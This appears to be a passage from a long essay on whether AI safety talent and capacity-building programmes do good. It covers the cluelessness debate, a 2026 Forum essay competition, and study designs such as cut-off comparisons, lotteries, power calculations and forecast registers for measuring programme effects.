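But there may be many five-step effects. If ten of them are each as large as the direct effect and all work against it, their expected harm is about four times the expected benefit. You can ignore them if they roughly cancel out, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to assume that they do. A simple rule may still be the best a busy donor can manage, but it doesn't justify much confidence about the total effect.

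### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, DiGiovanni summarised his argument for critics in *Cluelessness*, and the Effective Altruism Forum offered prizes for the best replies. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the Forum received 76 essays. The judges did not award the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges were DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who had supplied some of the argument's key points, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument holds up.

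Several critics discussed bracketing, or acting on the effects you can assess and setting the others aside. Clifton (2025) points out in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* that the suffering you expect a donation to prevent gives you a reason to donate. If you have no idea whether the donation's other effects are good or bad on balance, you might think that they give you no reason either way, and that you should therefore donate.

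Choosing which effects to set aside is difficult. You can be confident that bed nets save children's lives. But you might also be confident that buying them makes one particular wonderful future slightly less likely, and then set aside every other effect, including the lives saved. An essay by a writer called Impartial Partially, which shared second place, proposes asking how an action affects each person and leaving out everyone for whom you can't tell. The judges admired its reasoning but doubted that it would help anyone choose, because a donation may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

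Bracketing also helps AI safety less than its funders might hope. A course clearly benefits a student who enjoys it, but funders give away $150 million a year for the effects on everyone else, which are the ones in dispute. If they set those effects aside, they should probably buy bed nets instead. They could still count the risk that AI kills people who are alive today, but only if they can tell whether a programme raises or lowers it.

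Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). He imagines that you are so clueless about a claim that its probability could be below 1% or above 99%. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 people if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 people if it is false, or an action that saves one person for certain. By DiGiovanni's rule, you can't prefer either gamble to saving the one person, because each gamble would save less than one life on average under some reasonable probability for the claim.

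If you toss a coin to choose between the gambles, you will save 50 people on average, whatever the probability of the claim. Even by DiGiovanni's rule, tossing the coin is better than saving one person, so people are sometimes justified in preferring one action to another. Thornley concludes that you should avoid actions that aren't best on any reasonable set of probabilities, and choose an action that is uniquely best on at least one such set.

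This clever argument refutes the most sweeping version of DiGiovanni's conclusion, but it won't help much with choosing a programme to fund. Thornley's practical test for ruling out actions was to compare them with slight variations, such as giving a charity a cent more or less, and he conceded in the comments that this doesn't work. Clifton objected that an action can be the best on one set of probabilities and terrible on another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. A donor could therefore satisfy Thornley's rule by funding either a fellowship or a pause campaign.

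Donors can also combine projects, as Michael St. Jules has suggested. Suppose a fellowship does 10 units of good if alignment is easy and 4 units of harm if it is hard, while a pause campaign does 4 units of harm if alignment is easy and 10 units of good if it is hard. Neither is certain to help, but together they do 6 units of good in both cases. This works only if the projects don't interfere with each other. If their interaction did 7 units of harm, the donor would do net harm in both cases.

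The other essay in second place, Vinding (2026), *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, attacks the maximality rule. Magnus Vinding describes a choice between doing nothing and an action that might prevent a group from being tortured for life, or at worst add a nanosecond of torture. By the maximality rule you have no grounds for preferring the action, which seems absurd. He thinks that one action can be better than another to some degree. One simple way to measure this, compared with doing nothing, is

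*D* = (lowest value + highest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value),

for a range that includes both good and bad values. A range from −1 to 100 scores 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The fellowship worth between −20 and +30 scores 0.2, which is a weak case for it, and one extra unit of benefit raises the score to 0.24.

Vinding is right that a small chance of a slight harm shouldn't cancel an overwhelming case for acting. Clifton worries that nobody knows where the ranges end. If the fellowship's lowest value could as easily be −40 as −20, its score might be −0.14 instead of 0.2, and you no longer know whether to fund it. Vinding's method is therefore most useful for lopsided cases, which people rarely argue about.

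He puts research that improves our estimates first, then building up money and capable people for altruists to draw on later. He is more tentative about high-footprint work. So he also divides capacity building into better and worse kinds, but he divides it differently from Habryka, who would probably rather fund a public website than save the money.

The argument for research is that you should learn more before you choose. One critic of DiGiovanni modelled this as a period of exploration, after which you do whatever looks best. A defender of the cluelessness argument granted that this beats sticking to familiar projects if you have long enough, but objected that nobody knows how long they have and that exploring can backfire. In the comments, Vinding replied to DiGiovanni that unforeseen side effects weaken the case for preparing but don't destroy it, and that preparation is valuable partly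 because it helps people respond to things they hadn't thought of. That seems right for a few researchers working quietly, but less clearly so for a programme that sends hundreds of people into the AI industry, because many of its effects will be hard to undo by the time anyone understands them.

### What is left of "good for the world"

If DiGiovanni is right about total value, then once you count everyone who will ever live, Habryka can't say that any class of capacity building is bad in expectation, and Bergal can't say that most of it is good. A critic also can't conclude that funders should stop, because nobody can compare the total effects of stopping with those of continuing.

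It is also unclear which decisions the argument applies to. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) asks where the line falls between decisions we understand well enough to trust our best guess and decisions we don't. If any bizarre possibility can stop us from comparing two options, we can't even say that wearing a seat belt is good. But if the only effects we can't judge are those in the distant future, we can still judge much of what capacity building does.

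You can predict that a fellowship whose mentors work at AI companies will send more graduates to those companies than a journalism fellowship will. You can also predict that students will know more about AI after a good course, and test them to find out. Different kinds of programme could differ predictably in these more immediate outcomes even if nobody can know their total value. But to call a difference in where graduates work good or bad, you would still have to judge whether it is good for safety researchers to work at AI companies.

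DiGiovanni thinks that people who can't compare total consequences still have reasons to act with integrity and to care for those they love. Some of these reasons apply to capacity building. If a programme misleads recruits about their prospects or legislators about the evidence, you can object without knowing its long-term effects.

"Good for the world" could also mean good for people over the next few decades, as far as anyone can tell. Wiblin put the odds of doing good on that scale at around 60/40 for some technical safety work, and Karnofsky broadly agreed that such odds become more reasonable as you narrow your aims. Most of the March 2026 exchange concerned effects within those decades, since it was about whether programmes bring powerful AI sooner and whether they help people understand it. The participants would still disagree about how much a safety researcher or an extra year is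 worth, but evidence could change their minds on those questions.

Habryka's word "extremely" can still apply under the smaller meaning. A programme that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone alive today by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average, not counting future people, and one that raised the chance by the same amount would lead to about 8,000 more deaths.

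## What evidence would show a predictable split?

Better evidence could settle part of the disagreement between Habryka and Bergal, but only if they agree on what to measure before they see any results. Nobody can observe "good for the world" directly, so researchers need outcomes that stand in for it.

### Outcomes that could stand in for "good for the world"

The easiest outcome to check is the job someone holds five years after a programme, because it is usually on LinkedIn. But a job title doesn't show whether the work does any good, and five years is a long wait if powerful AI is close. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters suggests 18 months instead. She also points out that a graduate's new job adds nobody to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. To find out, you would have to ask the employer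 about the other candidates.

Accuracy is closer to what Habryka cares about. Researchers could ask graduates to each forecast 30 events in AI over the next year, and could check the graduates' older public statements against what happened. However, someone who predicts next year's models correctly could still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone. An excellent forecaster might also keep their forecasts private, or use the skill to build more powerful AI.

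To look for capture, you could compare how often safety staff publicly criticise their own company with how often they criticise its rivals for the same conduct. This would be unfair to people who object in private, which sometimes works better, and to people whose contracts stop them from speaking. Staff at a company that behaves well also have less to criticise.

Surveys could show whether officials and the public trust people who work on AI safety. But trust is only good if those people deserve it, and a charming lobbyist can win an official's trust and then mislead her. One big news story could also change the survey results more than any fellowship does.

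The same grants can look good or bad depending on which outcome is measured. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. Missing out raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by about 13 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-missers' papers over the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Part of this gap could arise because weaker scientists gave up after losing, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded some of the weaker winners to adjust for this.

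The split claim would gain support if some kinds of programme made things better and others made them worse, judged by outcomes both sides had accepted. If all kinds helped, but some more than others, that would count against Habryka, who says that some kinds help and others do harm.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Kairos, and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Yet she says all of them score their applicants and reject most of them, so they already have a comparison group. (Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results.)

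Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits those who get at least 80. Someone with 81 is hardly different from someone with 79. If 70% of the people just above the line work in AI safety two years later, and only 50% of those just below it do, the fellowship probably caused the difference. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

*The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) compares applicants just above and just below the selection line for Teach For America, which places graduates in poor American schools for two years. Staff gave applicants near the line a second look, and about a fifth of those offered a place turned it down, so crossing the line raised the chance of serving by about 36 percentage points rather than 100. The effect of serving is therefore the jump in the outcome at the line divided by 0.36. The share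 working in a school a year after finishing jumped by about 13 points, which implies that serving raised a person's chance of working in a school by 36.5 points. Only 31% of applicants answered the survey, but the response rate was about the same on both sides of the line.

Serving also made people 38 points more likely to say that teachers matter most to a student's success. *How Teach For America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022) made the same kind of comparison and found that participants were more in favor of raising the prestige of teaching. So a job can lead people to think more highly of their own profession. Habryka suspects that jobs at AI companies have a similar effect, and you could test this by comparing people who narrowly got such jobs with people who narrowly missed them. You would still have to find out whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

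*Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) studied about 6,000 applicants to a tutoring fellowship and found that tutoring raised the share who later applied to Teach For America from 6.7% to nearly 19%. It had little effect on education students, who had already chosen teaching. A safety fellowship may similarly do little for applicants who have already decided to work on AI safety. The study had no data on other routes into teaching, so some of the rejected applicants may have become teachers anyway.

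Rejected applicants often find an alternative, which makes a programme's effect look small. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 20%. They suggest that the effect was small partly because rejected applicants found other funding. Similarly, someone who narrowly misses MATS may get into another fellowship, and comparing them with someone who was accepted would then measure how much better MATS is than that fellowship.

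The method also provides little evidence about the strongest applicants. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which trains people for AI safety work, said it runs a course of 15 mostly for the best three. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She may be right, but her design can't test that. The design can help a funder decide whether a fellowship should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the fellowship should exist.

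A cut-off study also requires a programme that selects people by a clear cut-off. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* warns that the method doesn't fit many science funding programmes, because officials use their own judgement about whom to fund. MATS may not have a single cut-off, because mentors choose their own fellows.

### Drawing lots

A lottery avoids most of these problems because chance alone decides which of the near-equal applicants get in. The American Economic Association used one to assign places in a mentoring workshop for women economists. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, report that women who got places were more likely than those who didn't to stay in academia and to get tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 economics institutions.

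The example closest to AI safety comes from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to help animals. It tested one-hour calls, much like those of 80,000 Hours, on 134 applicants and a nine-week online course on 321. It offered the service to half of each group and turned down the other half. Six months later, it asked everyone about their attitudes, career plans, actions and expected impact. The share who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher among people offered a call than among those turned down for one.

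That would be a large effect for an hour's conversation, but it may not be real. More people in the control groups had stopped answering, so those who remained may have differed from the others. The research group Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The charity also looked up applicants on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on survey responses. Those results were promising too, though they covered only about a year.

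When a reader of Thomas-Walters's post suggested a lottery for one round of MATS, Kidd objected that AGI may be only a few years away and that every cohort counts. He worried that slightly weaker fellows would waste the time of the best mentors, who are volunteers and want to choose whom they work with.

MATS could avoid much of this by admitting its clear favourites as usual and drawing lots only for the last places. The British Academy does something similar with its small research grants. Its fellows check the quality of each application, about 60% pass, and the Academy chooses among those by lottery. Applications have risen by about 70% since the lottery began, so it doesn't seem to put people off.

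The ranking of applicants near the cutoff may be mostly noise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If selectors are that unsure, filling the last few places by lottery sacrifices very little.

### What a cohort of 100 can show

Suppose a fellowship has 200 near-equal applicants and admits 100 by lot. Half of those it turns away work in AI safety anyway. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is about

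√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect by the usual statistical standard, the effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is 20 points. The study would probably notice if the fellowship raised the share in AI safety from 50% to 70%, but it would usually miss a rise to 60%.

The study would be worse at detecting an effect on capabilities jobs, because few people take them. If the fellowship doubled the share of people in such jobs from 4% to 8%, the study would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the increase. It would need about 550 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

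Habryka's claim is even harder to test, because it compares the effects of different kinds of programme. With two fellowships of this size, one of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their effects is 10 points, so the effects would have to differ by about 28 points for the difference to be detected. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take around 780 people in each of the four groups. Nearly 1,600 of them would be fellows, and only about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026.

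Even that wouldn't be enough, because one fellowship may have a better director. If the effects of programmes of the same kind typically differ from their average by 10 points, then with five programmes of each kind, the two averages would often differ by 6 points through luck alone, however many people took part.

Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their data, since cohorts are small and a cut-off study needs even more people than a lottery. To test whether the split is predictable, researchers would have to pool the data separately for each kind of programme. A single study of 100 fellows is still worth doing, because it could show whether a fellowship creates most of its graduates' careers or hardly any.

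### A public register of forecasts

To show that a difference between kinds of programme was predictable, someone would have to write down predictions before seeing the results. Finding the difference afterwards wouldn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

For a register of forecasts, several judges could use a written rule, such as Habryka's test about incentives, to independently sort 20 new programmes into "good" and "harmful". They would then estimate the probability that a programme in each class will improve the agreed outcomes. Three years later, researchers who don't know how the judges sorted the programmes would determine which ones improved those outcomes. The forecasts should stay sealed until then, because funders who read them might fix the programmes that looked harmful.

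The usual measure of such forecasts' accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25.

Take ten programmes, five in each class. A judge gives those in the good class an 80% chance of improving the outcomes and those in the harmful class a 20% chance. Four of the good class do improve them, and so does one of the harmful class. The judge was on the right side eight times, for an error of 0.2² = 0.04 each, and on the wrong side twice, for 0.8² = 0.64 each. The score is

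(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

This is a good score, but sorting the programmes by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time. If one more programme in the harmful class had improved the outcomes, the score would have been 0.22, hardly better than always predicting 50%.

Habryka's predictions were about whole classes of programmes. Two classes provide only two averages to score, and anyone could get both right by luck, so the register applies each class forecast to every programme in the class.

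The test should also require the judges to agree, say on at least 17 of the 20 programmes, or donors can't rely on the rule. The forecast claim is only that an informed person can tell good programmes from harmful ones, so a judge who disagreed with all the others but kept scoring well would still support it. But donors would then have to ask that judge about each programme instead of applying the rule themselves.

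The judges should compete with simpler methods, such as assuming that a programme's next graduates will take the same kinds of jobs as its last ones. They should also compete with AI. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans researchers had written before running their studies. The models forecast 3,068 results from 39 papers with small errors, and their stated uncertainty was about right. If a model could do as well as Habryka from a programme's description, donors wouldn't need an insider's judgement. But the models might do much worse in AI safety, because it has almost no past trials to learn from, while economics has many.

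Habryka doesn't seem to have published any of the predictions he offered in March 2026, and nobody else seems to have set up a register of such predictions. Animal Advocacy Careers did record predictions before its trials, and it expected better results than it got. If people who run programmes are often too optimistic, funders shouldn't rely on their forecasts alone.

The forecast claim would be doubtful if several well-informed judges, including Habryka, predicted no better than someone who gave every programme the same probability. A failure of his short rule alone would be weaker evidence against the claim, since the rule isn't his full method.

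### When the comparison group is affected too

Cut-off and lottery comparisons can be misleading about undermining because they assume that a programme doesn't affect the people it turns away. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 rejected applicants compete for the same 100 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 50. With it, the fellows get 60 and the rejected applicants get 40. The comparison shows a benefit of 20 percentage points, although the field employs 100 of these people either way.

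*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of science funding in which applicants who narrowly won a competition later received more than twice as much money as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers stopped applying.

Damage to a shared reputation wouldn't show up in the comparison at all, because the rejected applicants would suffer as much as the fellows. To catch effects on other people, you have to compare whole places, as the researchers in Uganda did with villages. A funder could take 40 universities that already have an AI safety group and 40 that don't, and use a lottery to start a well-paid new fellowship at half of each. It would then measure everything that happens at each university, such as how many students enter the field, how much they know about AI, and whether the old group still has a leader. The interaction effect is

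(both − group only) − (fellowship only − neither).

With the numbers from the invented summer schools, this is (8 − 10) − (4 − 0) = −6.

The −6 might not be entirely due to the group, because universities with a group probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more interested students. But the first bracket compares only universities that had a group, and a lottery decided which of them got the fellowship, so a clearly negative value would mean the fellowship did harm there. The undermining claim would look weak if new programmes of the kinds Habryka distrusts raised the total as much at universities with a group as at those without one.

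A funder that doesn't want to exclude any university could offer the fellowship to all of them in random order, with a third starting each year, and compare those that have started with those still waiting. A new AI model or a scandal would affect both groups at once, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much. Kairos already supports many university groups and would be well placed to try this.

The main weakness is again the small sample. Suppose universities with a group send an average of four people a year into AI safety, and typically differ from that average by three. With 20 universities on each side of the comparison, the study could reliably detect only a change of at least about 2.7 people a year, or two thirds of the average. A fellowship in one city can also affect groups in another, because students read the same websites and apply for the same jobs.

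An experiment on officials could test whether ties to AI companies threaten the field's reputation, which comparing cities can't do because the whole country shares that reputation. Researchers could give congressional staff the same briefing on AI risk and tell a random half that many of the author's former colleagues work at AI companies. If that half trusted the briefing less, the ties would be a danger to the field's reputation. The experiment wouldn't show how often officials notice such ties when nobody points them out.

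### Effects that no trial could reach

A study of a few hundred people will probably include nobody who founds a company as important as OpenAI. Even if it did include one, you couldn't tell from one case whether the programme had led that person to found the company. A collapse of trust in the whole field is just as hard to study, because there is no other AI safety field to compare it with.

Historians can still learn something by comparing 20 movements that sent recruits into the industry they were worried about with 20 that mostly trained outsiders, to see which kept the trust of officials. They would have to choose the movements before looking at the outcomes, since a list of famous disasters would make any kind of recruiting look dangerous. The movements would also come from different countries and decades and differ in many other ways, so scholars might disagree about them as they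 do about nuclear assistance.

You can sometimes learn more about a single case from letters and minutes than from statistics. Altman's 2015 message to Musk, for example, reveals a motive for founding OpenAI that no careers survey would have found. You can also use dates to rule out causes. If legislators had stopped taking a charity's calls before a new fellowship opened, the fellowship couldn't have been the cause.
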